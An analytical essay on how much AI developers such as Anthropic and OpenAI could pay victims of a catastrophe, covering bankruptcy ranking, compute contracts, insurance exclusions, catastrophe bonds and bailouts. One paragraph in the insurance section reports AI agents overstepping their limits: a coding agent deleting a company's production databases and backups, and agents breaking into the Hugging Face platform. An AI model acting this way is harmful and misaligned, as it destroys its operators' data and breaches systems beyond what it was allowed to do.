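A developer that sells shares to pay victims will get only the price that prevails after the disaster. The same goes for shares a company holds in itself. A wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, set up for public benefit, holds about 847 million Anthropic shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. At $122.18 each, they are worth $103bn, but they would be worth nothing if Anthropic collapsed. An analyst who added them to Anthropic's cash would be counting on future profits that the collapse would wipe out.

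Market value can still matter to victims. Shares in Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, fell by more than 80% in about two months after its equipment started a deadly wildfire in November 2018, and the company then filed for bankruptcy. But Californians still needed electricity, so the business had a future. The court approved a plan that promised fire victims $13.5bn, half in cash and half in the utility's shares. Shares let victims benefit from future profits if the business survives. An AI developer with several close competitors is in a weaker position than a regional electricity monopoly.

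Subtracting Anthropic's $249bn in cash from its $1.63tn market value leaves about $1.38tn as the value of its future business. To pay $1tn in damages, Anthropic would need all its cash and another $751bn, so the business would have to keep about 54% of its value through the disaster. Victims could collect about $387bn if the business kept a tenth of its value, and at most $249bn if it kept none.

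### What the owners would lose

If the company fails, its owners lose its whole market value, whether or not victims can collect any of it. Market value is therefore a reasonable first estimate of the owners' stake, S, but a poor estimate of the payable amount, A. Based on the December figures, Anthropic's S was about $1.63tn, more than six times its cash.

A $1tn catastrophe that destroyed Anthropic would leave a compensation gap of at least $751bn before any insurance, but no incentive gap by the simple measure, because the owners would lose more than the $1tn of harm. At the share price of 25 November, there would have been an incentive gap of about $15bn. A week of trading can eliminate a gap of that size, so the estimate deserves little confidence, but S is still clearly much larger than A.

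The calculation also assumes that the catastrophe would destroy the company. If customers stayed, the owners would still lose most of what they have if a court awarded $1tn, but might lose very little if the victims couldn't win in court. S is the most the owners could lose, and their actual loss in a given catastrophe has to be estimated separately.

Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of Anthropic, but a special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters. They can therefore decide most matters while bearing only about a tenth of the owners' loss. That would still be an enormous loss for seven people, since their stake was worth nearly $150bn at the offer price and each of them planned to sell only about $250m of shares in the offering.

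### Who gets paid first in bankruptcy

If a developer can't pay everyone, American bankruptcy law sets the order.

1. Lenders with collateral, known as secured lenders, come first. They can take the proceeds of whatever the company pledged to them, up to the amount of the debt. If the collateral sells for too little, they join the unsecured creditors for the rest.
2. The costs of the bankruptcy itself follow, including lawyers' fees and the bills for keeping the company running. Limited amounts of unpaid wages and certain taxes also rank here.
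3. Unsecured creditors share what remains in proportion to their claims. They include suppliers, bondholders without collateral and, in most cases, tort victims.
4. Shareholders get anything left over.

People injured by a product or an attack thus rank behind a bank that was able to negotiate for collateral, and equally with a supplier that could have asked for payment in advance. In a liquidation, punitive damages rank lower still, behind ordinary unsecured claims. This would make them less effective after a disaster that bankrupts the company, but not after the near misses Weil has in mind, when the developer can still pay.

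Suppose a developer has $10bn in assets and owes $6bn to secured lenders, and its bankruptcy costs $0.5bn. That leaves $3.5bn for the unsecured creditors, who are victims with claims of $100bn and suppliers with claims of $16bn. Victims hold 100/116 of those claims, so they collect about $3bn, less than a third of the developer's assets.

In general, if a company fails and D is the damages a court awards, the amount victims can collect from the company's own resources is

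$$A_{\text{own}} = \min\left(D,\ (C + V - P) \times \frac{D}{D + U}\right)$$

where C is cash, V is what the rest of the business is worth after the disaster, P is everything that ranks ahead of the victims, and U is the total of other unsecured claims. If P exceeds C and V together, victims collect nothing. A company's accounts give a good figure for C and some guidance on P. For AI developers, U and V are the difficult ones.

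### What computing contracts add to the queue

AI developers sign contracts for computing power years before they need it. In Anthropic's October filing, the table that should have shown its total commitments was blank, as it had been in every confidential draft, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, so journalists had to add up the individual contracts. Commentary on the filing put the total at roughly $800bn, and Muppidi and Hirsch put it at up to $807bn. The amendment of 2 November gave the total as $895.4bn. The amendment of 10 November raised it to $900.9bn, with $70.7bn due in the year to September 2027 and about half due through 2030. The total excludes another $150bn to $175bn of possible payments that carry no fixed dollar commitment.

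The $800bn figure was therefore about $100bn too low. Most of either total is payment for computing that Anthropic hasn't yet received, so it isn't a debt in the ordinary sense. While the business is healthy, the contracts produce the revenue that pays for them. If the business fails, they become competing claims, whose size depends on the contract terms. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that in an earlier draft of the filing, when the known commitments came to $518bn, Anthropic described about 80% of the money as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Those commitments included at least $111.1bn to Google and $110bn to Amazon, but an agreement with xAI worth up to $84.5bn was largely cancelable at 90 days' notice.

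A bankrupt company can reject such contracts, which leaves the supplier with an unsecured claim for its loss. That loss is usually smaller than the contract price, because the supplier no longer has to provide the service and can rent the same chips to somebody else. Courts would also reduce claims for payments due many years later. The competing claims would therefore be much smaller than the full $900.9bn, but it would be wrong to ignore them.

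The table shows what victims could collect if Anthropic failed with $249bn in cash, nothing else of value and no secured debt.

| Damages awarded | No contract claims | Suppliers claim a quarter ($225bn) | Suppliers claim everything ($901bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $20bn | $20bn | $5bn |
| $100bn | $100bn | $77bn | $25bn |
| $1tn | $249bn | $203bn | $131bn |

Suppliers' claims reduce victims' compensation by a larger proportion in smaller catastrophes. With $1tn in damages, victims would still receive most of the cash, even in the last column, because their own claims are so large. With $100bn in damages, the same contracts could reduce what victims receive by three-quarters.

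The figure of a quarter is only an illustration. Suppliers might claim less if one developer failed while demand for AI kept growing, because they would quickly find new customers. They would find few if the catastrophe turned people against AI in general. The type of chip also matters. An analyst at the rating agency KBRA, cited by UA.News, considered Google's chips harder to lease again than Nvidia's because they suit a narrower range of users.

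Some of the equipment won't belong to the developer. In October, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63bn of chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, the leasing company could ordinarily take its equipment back, and victims would have no claim to it. Broadcom has promised to make up the difference if the equipment then sells for less than 72.5% of the amount outstanding. That promise protects only the lenders, and Broadcom would probably try to recover from Anthropic whatever it had paid.

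Lawsuits over a catastrophe may take years, and a developer's computing bills would keep coming due in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated that the five computing deals with the largest stated amounts would cost an average of $103bn a year once suppliers had delivered everything. Third-quarter revenue was about $68bn at an annual rate. A company that lost its customers and kept paying its suppliers could spend $249bn before the first victims won their case. Victims would do better if the company filed for bankruptcy early, because filing generally stops payments on old debts and makes all creditors wait.

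### When a parent company owns the developer

Limited liability protects corporate shareholders as well as individual ones. If a subsidiary causes a disaster, victims can ordinarily claim only the subsidiary's assets, even if its parent is one of the richest companies in the world. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about a polluted chemical plant, that a parent isn't liable for a subsidiary's acts just because it owns and controls the subsidiary. Victims have two main ways to reach the parent's assets. They can persuade a court to pierce the corporate veil, typically by showing that the parent abused the subsidiary's separate status, or they can show that the parent itself did something wrong.

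The second route may be more promising in AI cases. If a parent's own staff trained the model, decided to release it or ran the servers, victims could sue the parent for its own negligence. So an analyst has to find out which legal entity did what. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, works closely with the company that runs Google's search engine and data centers, so a claim over Gemini would probably reach a company with very large assets. xAI, which develops the Grok models, belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. If xAI operates as a separate company and makes its own decisions, victims might be unable to claim SpaceX's assets, such as its rockets and satellites.

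Google and Amazon own parts of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, but shareholders of this kind lose only their investment. An estimate of what Anthropic could pay should therefore exclude Amazon's cash, unless Amazon had guaranteed Anthropic's debts or contributed to the harm itself.

A parent may also choose to pay. Its customers and regulators might not forgive it for abandoning victims, and it may want to keep the subsidiary in business. An estimate of A should normally exclude money that nobody could force the parent to pay, or list it separately.

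### The finances of seven companies

The table gives the main measures for the largest American developers. The figures for Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon come from their annual reports for 2025 and are rounded to the nearest $5bn. Microsoft's financial year ended in June 2025 and the others' in December. All four have been spending heavily on data centers, so the figures in their latest quarterly reports will differ.

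| Company | Cash and short-term investments | Net assets | Cash flow from operations | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $249bn, after the November share sales | Distorted by convertible notes | $3.9bn in half a year | $1.63tn (3 December 2026) |
| OpenAI | Not public | Not public | Not public | $1.25tn to $1.4tn (sought from private investors) |
| Alphabet | $125bn | $415bn | $165bn a year | Trillions |
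| Microsoft | $95bn | $345bn | $135bn a year | Trillions |
| Meta | $80bn | $215bn | $115bn a year | Over $1tn |
| Amazon | $125bn | $410bn | $140bn a year | Trillions |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Raised $85.7bn in June 2026 | Not compared | Not compared | $1.77tn (at its June offer price) |

OpenAI's row is the weakest. The company has filed confidentially for a share sale, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled one out for this year. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30bn at a valuation of about $1.4tn. By December the target valuation had fallen to $1.25tn, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Both valuations are prices OpenAI hoped investors would pay, not measures of how much cash it has. SpaceX raised its $85.7bn by selling shares and may have spent some of it since.

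### Could each developer survive a $20bn bill?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether each developer could survive being found liable for about $20bn. He chose that amount because he judged it to be roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, not as a forecast of what an AI catastrophe would cost. Among the reference losses, it is twice the estimate for NotPetya and less than a sixth of the estimate for Hurricane Katrina.

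Using figures from mid-2025, Trout found it extremely unlikely that the bill would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Each had net assets and revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. (His footnotes cite pages on total assets, which are before debts, but the four companies' net assets were large enough to support the same conclusion.)

By contrast, he thought a sudden $20bn liability would plausibly bankrupt start-ups such as Mistral, Cohere, Imbue and Scale AI. Their assets were mostly software, reputation and the knowledge of their staff, and Californian law lets staff leave for a competitor. He thought Anthropic, then valued at about $60bn, might escape bankruptcy by raising more money. He was unsure about OpenAI, then valued at $300bn, because its investors could either put in more money or rush to sell.

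Trout considered xAI financially safer than its revenue suggested, partly because Musk was worth about $374bn. This is the least convincing part of the test, because Musk could have chosen to rescue xAI but victims couldn't ordinarily have forced him to. The company's chips were a better reason, although Trout valued the ones it had at only about $4bn and didn't know whether xAI owned them.

Anthropic now passes the test it failed on Trout's figures. Its cash is about four times the whole company's valuation in those figures, and a $20bn bill would take 8% of that cash. OpenAI would probably pass too. Even if a disaster cut a $1.25tn valuation by 90%, OpenAI could in principle raise $20bn by selling new investors about 14% of the company. SpaceX could pay from the proceeds of its listing if a court let victims claim them. Smaller developers still fail. In Trout's figures, Imbue was worth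 about $1bn and Mistral about $6bn, so neither could have paid $20bn however the payable amount was measured.

Raising the bill to $100bn, a little below the damage from Katrina, and then to $1tn separates the larger companies.

| Company | $20bn | $100bn | $1tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, from cash | Yes, if enough customers stay | Only if the business keeps over half its value |
| OpenAI | Probably, by raising money | Uncertain | Only if it keeps at least 70% to 80% of its value |
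| Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon | Yes | Yes, with less than a year's cash flow | Only by giving victims much of the company |
| Meta | Yes | Yes, with most of a year's cash flow | Very doubtful |
| SpaceX | Yes, if victims can reach it | Probably, by raising money | Only if it keeps over half its value |

Anthropic could pay $100bn in damages today and have $149bn left. Even with no revenue, that would cover the $70.7bn due for computing by September 2027, but not the roughly $380bn due after that through 2030. If its customers left, Anthropic would fail, and how much the victims received would depend on whether they had collected before the suppliers made their claims.

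No company on the list could pay $1tn from cash. That sum is more than twice Alphabet's net assets, and paying it would take about six years of Alphabet's cash flow, even if the company built no new data centers. Alphabet might still be able to pay more of it than a specialized developer with the same market value. People would probably keep using its search engine after a disaster with one of its AI models, so a bankruptcy court would still have much of the company's value to distribute. Anthropic has little business besides Claude, so it would probably lose more of its value in a similar disaster.

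## Adding what insurers and bond investors would pay

After a developer's own resources, the next source of money for victims is its insurance. Insurance money has one advantage over cash in the bank. In an American bankruptcy, the proceeds of a liability policy generally go to people with claims that the policy covers, so lenders and computing suppliers can't take a share of them. The formula for what victims can collect gains one term:

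$$A = \min(D,\ A_{\text{own}} + I)$$

*I* is the amount insurers and bond investors would actually pay after the catastrophe, which can be far less than the policy limits. It counts towards the payable amount but not towards the owners' stake.

### The cover developers have bought

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks, with help from the insurance broker Aon. That figure came from one person who knew about the policy, but another person said the amount was much lower, according to a copy of the article, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. The newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank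 CSIS, also gives the $300m figure, but it probably comes from the same report and so isn't independent confirmation.

Kevin Kalinich, who leads Aon's work on cyber risk, told the Financial Times he thought the insurance market as a whole could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m from a single company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. This is a broker's judgment, and no developer is known to hold that much cover for AI risks.

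The market had not grown much a year later. George Lewin-Smith, the chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal in an October 2026 report, which Hindustan Times ran as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, that the biggest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The reinsurer Munich Re told the newspaper that its policy for errors by AI models paid up to $50m. CSIS likewise found that specialist AI policies had maximum limits of $25m to $50m per customer. A developer could get $500m of cover by combining ten $50m policies, if ten insurers were willing to insure the same model.

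Nick Studer, who runs the insurance-broking arm of Marsh, told the Wall Street Journal that insurance capacity was too small but changing, so the $300m figure for OpenAI's cover may be out of date. Even if that cover had tripled to $900m, it would still be below the $1bn property-damage threshold in California's definition of a catastrophe.

Developers have also considered insuring themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both looked at using investors' money to settle lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, which is an insurance company owned by the business it insures, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek summary of a Financial Times report. If OpenAI put $5bn of its cash into a captive, an analyst who counted both that cash and the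 cover would be counting the same money twice. A captive could still help victims by keeping the money from being spent on chips.

Anthropic has already faced a bill five times the $300m of cover reported for OpenAI, in a dispute where nobody was injured. It agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5bn to settle a copyright case, and some of that was to come from its own funds, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025).

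A year later, Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 filing that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported. It also said it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

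The warning is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly so that shareholders can't later complain they weren't told. Anthropic also didn't say how large an incident it had in mind or how much insurers could pay. But it had good reason to know what insurers were offering, and its account matches what the brokers and insurers said.

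### Why insurers may pay less than the limit

A policy limit caps what an insurer will pay, and large policies usually have more than one. An aggregate limit caps the total for the policy period, normally a year. A per-claim limit, which is often much lower, caps the total for everything that follows from one mistake. Trout gives the example of a technology company with a $5m per-claim limit that suffers a data breach. If 100,000 customers are affected and they file 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5m in total. A catastrophe that began with one faulty model could likewise count as a single claim, however many people it hurt.

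Earlier lawsuits can also use up the aggregate limit before the catastrophe happens. Many policies deduct the company's legal fees from the same limit. Some insurers set a lower limit for AI claims. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes $5m of cyber insurance that might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

Exclusions can reduce an insurer's payment to nothing. Trout considers it all but guaranteed that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. These are among the main ways people expect AI to cause a catastrophe. In the earlier example of a cyberattack on a power grid, courts would award $6.9bn, but an infrastructure exclusion could leave the developer to pay all of it.

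The war exclusion is less certain to work. After the NotPetya cyberattack, insurers refused to pay Merck about $1.4bn for its losses, arguing that the Russian military had carried out the attack. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023 because the exclusion's wording applied to traditional warfare, and the two sides later settled. But by then Lloyd's had told its insurers to explicitly exclude major state-backed cyberattacks from their cyber policies. A developer may be unable to rely on Merck's victory, because its own policy could have the newer wording.

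Exclusions specific to AI are spreading too. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced several in January 2026. One, CG 40 47, removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Another, CG 40 48, removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. For a developer whose only product is a generative model, the broader form would remove almost everything its general liability policy might otherwise cover.

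CSIS cites an April 2026 report in The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers applied for such exclusions in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, or about 48 per state.

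These figures count permissions to exclude AI, so they don't mean that 80% of cover has disappeared. American International Group told a regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusions immediately. Marsh said it would advise clients to leave insurers that imposed them. Bloomberg Law called the rollout limited so far and said policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for cyber incidents or professional services, which insurers could also apply to AI.

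More than 90% of the AI risk that insurers now cover is in policies that don't mention AI, according to Aon. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout notes that courts tend to resolve ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favor, so victims might win money from insurers that never meant to cover AI. This is the best reason not to set *I* at zero, although it is likely to weaken each year as policies are renewed with the exclusions.

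Even a policy without a relevant exclusion may not cover an accident in which an AI agent acts on its own. In April 2026 a coding agent using valid credentials deleted the production databases and backups of the company PocketOS. Infosecurity Magazine points out that cyber policies usually assume an intruder, so an accident like this may not count as an insured event. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* raises the same doubt about the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Some specialist AI policies exclude systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out every frontier model.

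Suppose a developer has $100m each of general liability, cyber, and errors and omissions insurance (which covers mistakes in professional services), for a total of $300m. A terrorist then uses its model to make a virus that kills thousands of people. Cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury, according to a CNBC report summarized in Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, and errors and omissions policies often do too. The general liability policy would normally cover injuries, but the insurer may have added Verisk's exclusion or one of the communicable disease exclusions that became common after COVID-19, so the victims might get nothing. If a flaw in the model had instead exposed customers' financial data, the cyber and errors and omissions policies might together pay up to $200m.

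### Why correlated losses keep limits low

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1m claim. It should expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100m, and the total will usually be within $20m of that. An insurer with $130m available could almost always pay.

Now suppose that all 10,000 customers depend on the same AI model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing for everyone at once. Expected claims are still $100m a year, but they now come as $10bn in one year out of 100, on average, and nothing in the other years. When the model failed, an insurer with $130m could pay only 1.3% of what it owed. Losses that hit many policyholders at once are called correlated losses, and pooling them gives an insurer little protection.

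Even a weak connection between the policies matters. With *n* policies, each with probability *p* of a claim of size *m*, and a correlation of *ρ* between any two of them, the standard deviation of the total is

$$m\sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

In the example, raising the correlation from zero to only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about $10m to about $100m, which is as large as the expected loss. Insurers normally make their losses more predictable by selling more policies, but that helps very little when losses are correlated even this weakly.

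A developer's insurer probably also covers many businesses that use the developer's model. If the model failed, the insurer would face claims from the developer and those customers at the same time. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an Aon executive told the Financial Times the industry could not absorb 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. CSIS compares such a failure to terrorism or a pandemic rather than to ordinary accidents.

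Insurers can't yet measure the correlation well either. *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026), published by Risk & Insurance, summarizes a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that the usual tests of AI models don't measure whether failures would hit many policyholders at once. An insurer that doesn't know whether *ρ* is 0 or 0.01 will tend to assume 0.01, charge more and offer less coverage. Some insurers have already excluded events in which one AI failure affects many customers.

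### The most that insurers could offer one company

Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, based the $20bn in his solvency test on the largest property and casualty policies (which cover damage and liability) in other industries. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, seem to be in the low billions of dollars. Some companies hold several, but he was certain that none had more than $20bn of coverage in total.

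For AI, $20bn is a generous ceiling, 40 times Kalinich's upper figure and at least 67 times OpenAI's reported cover. Airlines and nuclear operators also have decades of accident records, which insurers use to set prices. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) notes that AI insurers lack such records, and that the technology is changing so fast that past incidents may be a poor guide to future ones. An estimate for a developer today should use about $500m, with $20bn as the optimistic case.

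Insurers as a whole have much more money than this. American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus, meaning net assets after setting money aside for claims they already expect, of about $1.1tn in 2023. It has probably grown by $100bn or so since. In principle, $1.1tn could pay for Hurricane Katrina nearly nine times.

But that surplus already backs every other policy those insurers have sold. Premiums are about $0.9tn a year, and Trout roughly estimates that if they average 2% to 3% of the amount insured, total cover is $30tn to $45tn, or $27 to $41 for each dollar of surplus. His main text instead guesses that total cover is at most about ten times the surplus, which doesn't fit this arithmetic. Insurers can promise so much because they don't expect every house to burn down in the same year. If they spent the surplus on an AI catastrophe, they might be unable to pay claims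 from the next hurricane.

The surplus also belongs to many separate companies, and an insurer that has sold no AI cover owes the victims nothing. One that has sold too much can go bankrupt while its competitors keep their surplus. Insurers also tend to withdraw cover after a shock. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them more than $30bn, and many then stopped covering terrorism until the government agreed to share the losses.

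Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, had about $750bn of capital worldwide in late 2025, but adding this to the limits of developers' insurance policies would count some of the same money twice. If an insurer sells a developer a $500m policy and passes $400m of the risk to a reinsurer, victims can still collect only $500m. Reinsurance makes it easier for the insurer to offer the policy and more certain that it will pay. The $750bn also has to cover storms, earthquakes and other disasters, which have cost insurers more than $100bn in most recent years.

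### What bond investors could add

A catastrophe bond covers disaster losses with money from investors instead of an insurer. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets as collateral. The company that wants protection pays them a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium. If a specified disaster happens, the collateral pays for the damage and investors lose some or all of their money. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends.

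Investors had about $60bn in catastrophe bonds at the end of 2025, mostly for hurricanes and earthquakes. Estimates of reinsurance capital usually include this money, so adding it to the $750bn would count it twice. Victims of an AI catastrophe couldn't use it either, because each bond pays only for the disaster specified in its terms.

Reti and Weil proposed bonds for AI in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). They assumed that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year. If the bond always lost everything when it paid out, that would mean a 1-in-50 chance of a payout each year. Investors in catastrophe bonds demand several times their expected loss, and Reti and Weil expected them to want more than usual for a new and poorly understood risk. They therefore set the coupon at the expected loss plus four to six times that amount:

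$$2\% + (4 \text{ to } 6) \times 2\% = 10\% \text{ to } 14\%$$

They then supposed that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would each pay $10m a year, which they thought plausible for companies already spending hundreds of millions on safety. The total of $50m a year would support about $350m at the higher coupon ($50m ÷ 0.14) and $500m at the lower one ($50m ÷ 0.10).

That is the total for all five companies. If each had its own bond, victims of any one company could collect only about $70m to $100m. If they shared one, the first catastrophe could leave nothing for victims of a second. Reti and Weil thought the market could grow to between $3bn and $5bn within years if regulators required the bonds, more companies took part and investors gained confidence. At the same coupons, that would cost $300m to $700m a year, or $60m to $140m for each of the five.

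The result depends heavily on the 2% expected loss, which is a guess. If investors expected to lose 5% a year and wanted the same multiples, the coupon would be 25% to 35%, and $50m would support only $143m to $200m of bonds. Reti and Weil suggest that if the bonds didn't sell at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also turn the bonds down only because they don't understand them.

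AI bonds also have the disadvantage that an AI catastrophe would probably cause AI shares to fall just as the bonds lost their value. Other catastrophe bonds usually do well or badly for reasons unrelated to the rest of an investor's savings. An earthquake in Japan, for example, has little effect on American share prices. Reti and Weil reply that investors in AI bonds could also bet against technology shares. But those bets cost money, so investors would probably want a higher coupon to pay for them.

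Whether victims benefit also depends on the trigger, the event that releases the collateral. Reti and Weil describe three kinds:

- A court award is accurate, but victims might wait years for it.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to more than a certain amount of resources, allows quick payment. But a real catastrophe might not meet the definition.
- A total for AI-related losses across the industry avoids arguments about which company was at fault, but it gives each developer less reason to prevent its own accidents.

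They suggest combining the first two, so that a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court decides who receives it. An analyst should count a bond only for catastrophes that would meet its trigger, and only if its terms reserve the money for victims. If the bond pays the developer instead and the developer goes bankrupt, suppliers could claim a share of the money.

Within those limits, the money is more dependable than an ordinary insurance policy. Investors hand it over as collateral before the disaster, so it remains available even after a correlated loss that could bankrupt an insurer.

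### How far the money would go

The table shows what share of each reference loss each amount could cover. It assumes that no exclusion applies and that a court awards the whole loss, so the shares are the most that victims could recover.

| Reference loss | $300m (OpenAI's reported cover) | $500m (Kalinich; first AI bonds) | $5bn (later AI bonds) | $20bn (Trout's ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
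| $1bn (state threshold for property) | 30% | 50% | All | All |
| $5.4bn (CrowdStrike) | 6% | 9% | 93% | All |
| $10bn (NotPetya) | 3% | 5% | 50% | All |
| $125bn (Katrina) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 4% | 16% |
| $3.5tn (Lloyd's scenario) | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| $16.2tn (COVID-19) | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 0.1% |

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, has estimated that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100bn in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Some in the industry dismissed the company's warnings as marketing for its insurance. If the figure is right, the highest conceivable cover would pay for a fifth of that damage, and OpenAI's reported cover would pay for 0.3%.

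Paying for a Katrina-scale catastrophe entirely with bonds would take $125bn of collateral, about twice the size of the whole catastrophe-bond market. At a coupon of 10% to 14%, the bonds would cost $12.5bn to $17.5bn a year, roughly a fifth to a quarter of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

Insurance adds proportionally least to what the largest developers could pay. Adding $500m to Anthropic's $249bn in cash raises what victims could collect by 0.2%, and even $20bn raises it by only 8%. Trout also doubts that insurers could do much about the largest developers' inability to pay, because they already control so much money. He is more hopeful about smaller developers. If a start-up that could pay $200m itself bought $500m of cover and then caused $1bn of property damage, the cover would reduce the unpaid share from 80% to 30%. In a $10bn disaster, the unpaid share would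 fall only from 98% to 93%.

The start-up might also struggle to afford the cover. A $500m policy would cost $10m to $15m a year at Trout's average rate of 2% to 3%, but $50m to $70m at the coupon Reti and Weil expect for AI bonds. At the higher price, a company with $200m and no other income would run out of money in three or four years. Anthropic could easily afford that price, but $500m of cover would hardly change what its victims could collect.

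## Deciding how to count government money

After a large enough catastrophe, victims would look to the government for whatever the developer and its insurers couldn't pay. People call almost any such help a bailout, whether the government pays the victims, rescues the firm, caps its liability by law, or pays for the emergency response. A liability cap can leave victims worse off, and money spent rescuing the firm may never reach them, so an analyst shouldn't add "government money" to the payable amount as a single figure.

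### Four kinds of bailout

The earlier developer's victims could collect $4bn, and its owners have $10bn at stake. If the developer causes a $100bn disaster, the compensation gap is $96bn and the incentive gap is $90bn.

If Congress pays the victims $60bn, the compensation gap falls to $36bn but the incentive gap stays at $90bn, so the money belongs on a separate line, outside the payable amount (A). If Congress also requires victims who take its money to give up their lawsuits, the developer keeps some of what it would have paid them, and the incentive gap can grow.

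Now suppose the government lends the developer $20bn to keep it in business. Victims gain only if the money reaches them, and it may go to suppliers and staff instead. The effect on incentives depends on what the owners expected beforehand. The incentive gap was $95bn if they expected to keep shares worth $5bn, or $90bn if they expected the government to take all their shares in return for the loan.

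A liability cap costs the government nothing, which makes it easy to overlook. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer describe the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser regulation. A cap is a covert bailout. If the law capped the developer's damages at $2bn, victims would collect $2bn instead of $4bn. The insurer would pay $1bn of that, so if customers stayed, the owners would lose only $1bn and the incentive gap would be $99bn.

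But a $20bn cap would change neither gap, because this developer could never have paid $20bn. Trout therefore argues that a cap need not make developers careless. If lawmakers set it well above what developers could pay and require insurance up to that level, victims can collect more than they could without the law. This argument is much weaker for the richest developers, because a $20bn cap would be far below the $249bn that victims could collect from Anthropic's cash.

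The emergency response includes the soldiers, hospitals, vaccines and repair crews that a government provides regardless of who is to blame. It reduces the harm, but its cost is part of the loss (L). Many American courts won't let a government charge a negligent company for ordinary rescue work unless a statute allows it. A federal law allows it for oil spills, but no such law exists for AI. Trout looked briefly at the Deepwater Horizon spill and found that the companies involved relied on public money and services at first but received little charity in the end.

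| What the government does | Compensation gap | Incentive gap | Place in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays victims | Government money fills some of it | No change, unless victims must give up their claims | A separate line, outside A |
| Rescues the firm | Smaller only if the money reaches victims | Larger by whatever the owners expect to keep | Outside A; reduce the owners' stake (S) |
| Caps liability | Larger if the cap is below what victims could have collected | Larger if the cap is below what the owners would have lost | Lower the damages (D), and so A |
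| Pays for the emergency response | Includes the cost, unless the government can recover it | Includes the cost, unless the government can recover it | Add the cost to L and nothing to A |

### Why governments struggle to refuse

A firm that expects others to rescue it may take less care or buy less insurance, a problem economists call charity hazard. A government could try to prevent this by announcing that it will never help, but developers may not believe the announcement.

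Suppose a developer's collapse would cost the rest of the economy $50bn, and a $20bn rescue would prevent this. Before any disaster, the government does best by ruling out a rescue, because that gives the developer a reason to invest in safety. After the disaster, the developer has already made its safety decisions, and refusing to help would leave the country $30bn worse off than paying for a rescue. The developer can predict that the government will change its mind. Congress could ban rescues by statute, but a later Congress could repeal the ban.

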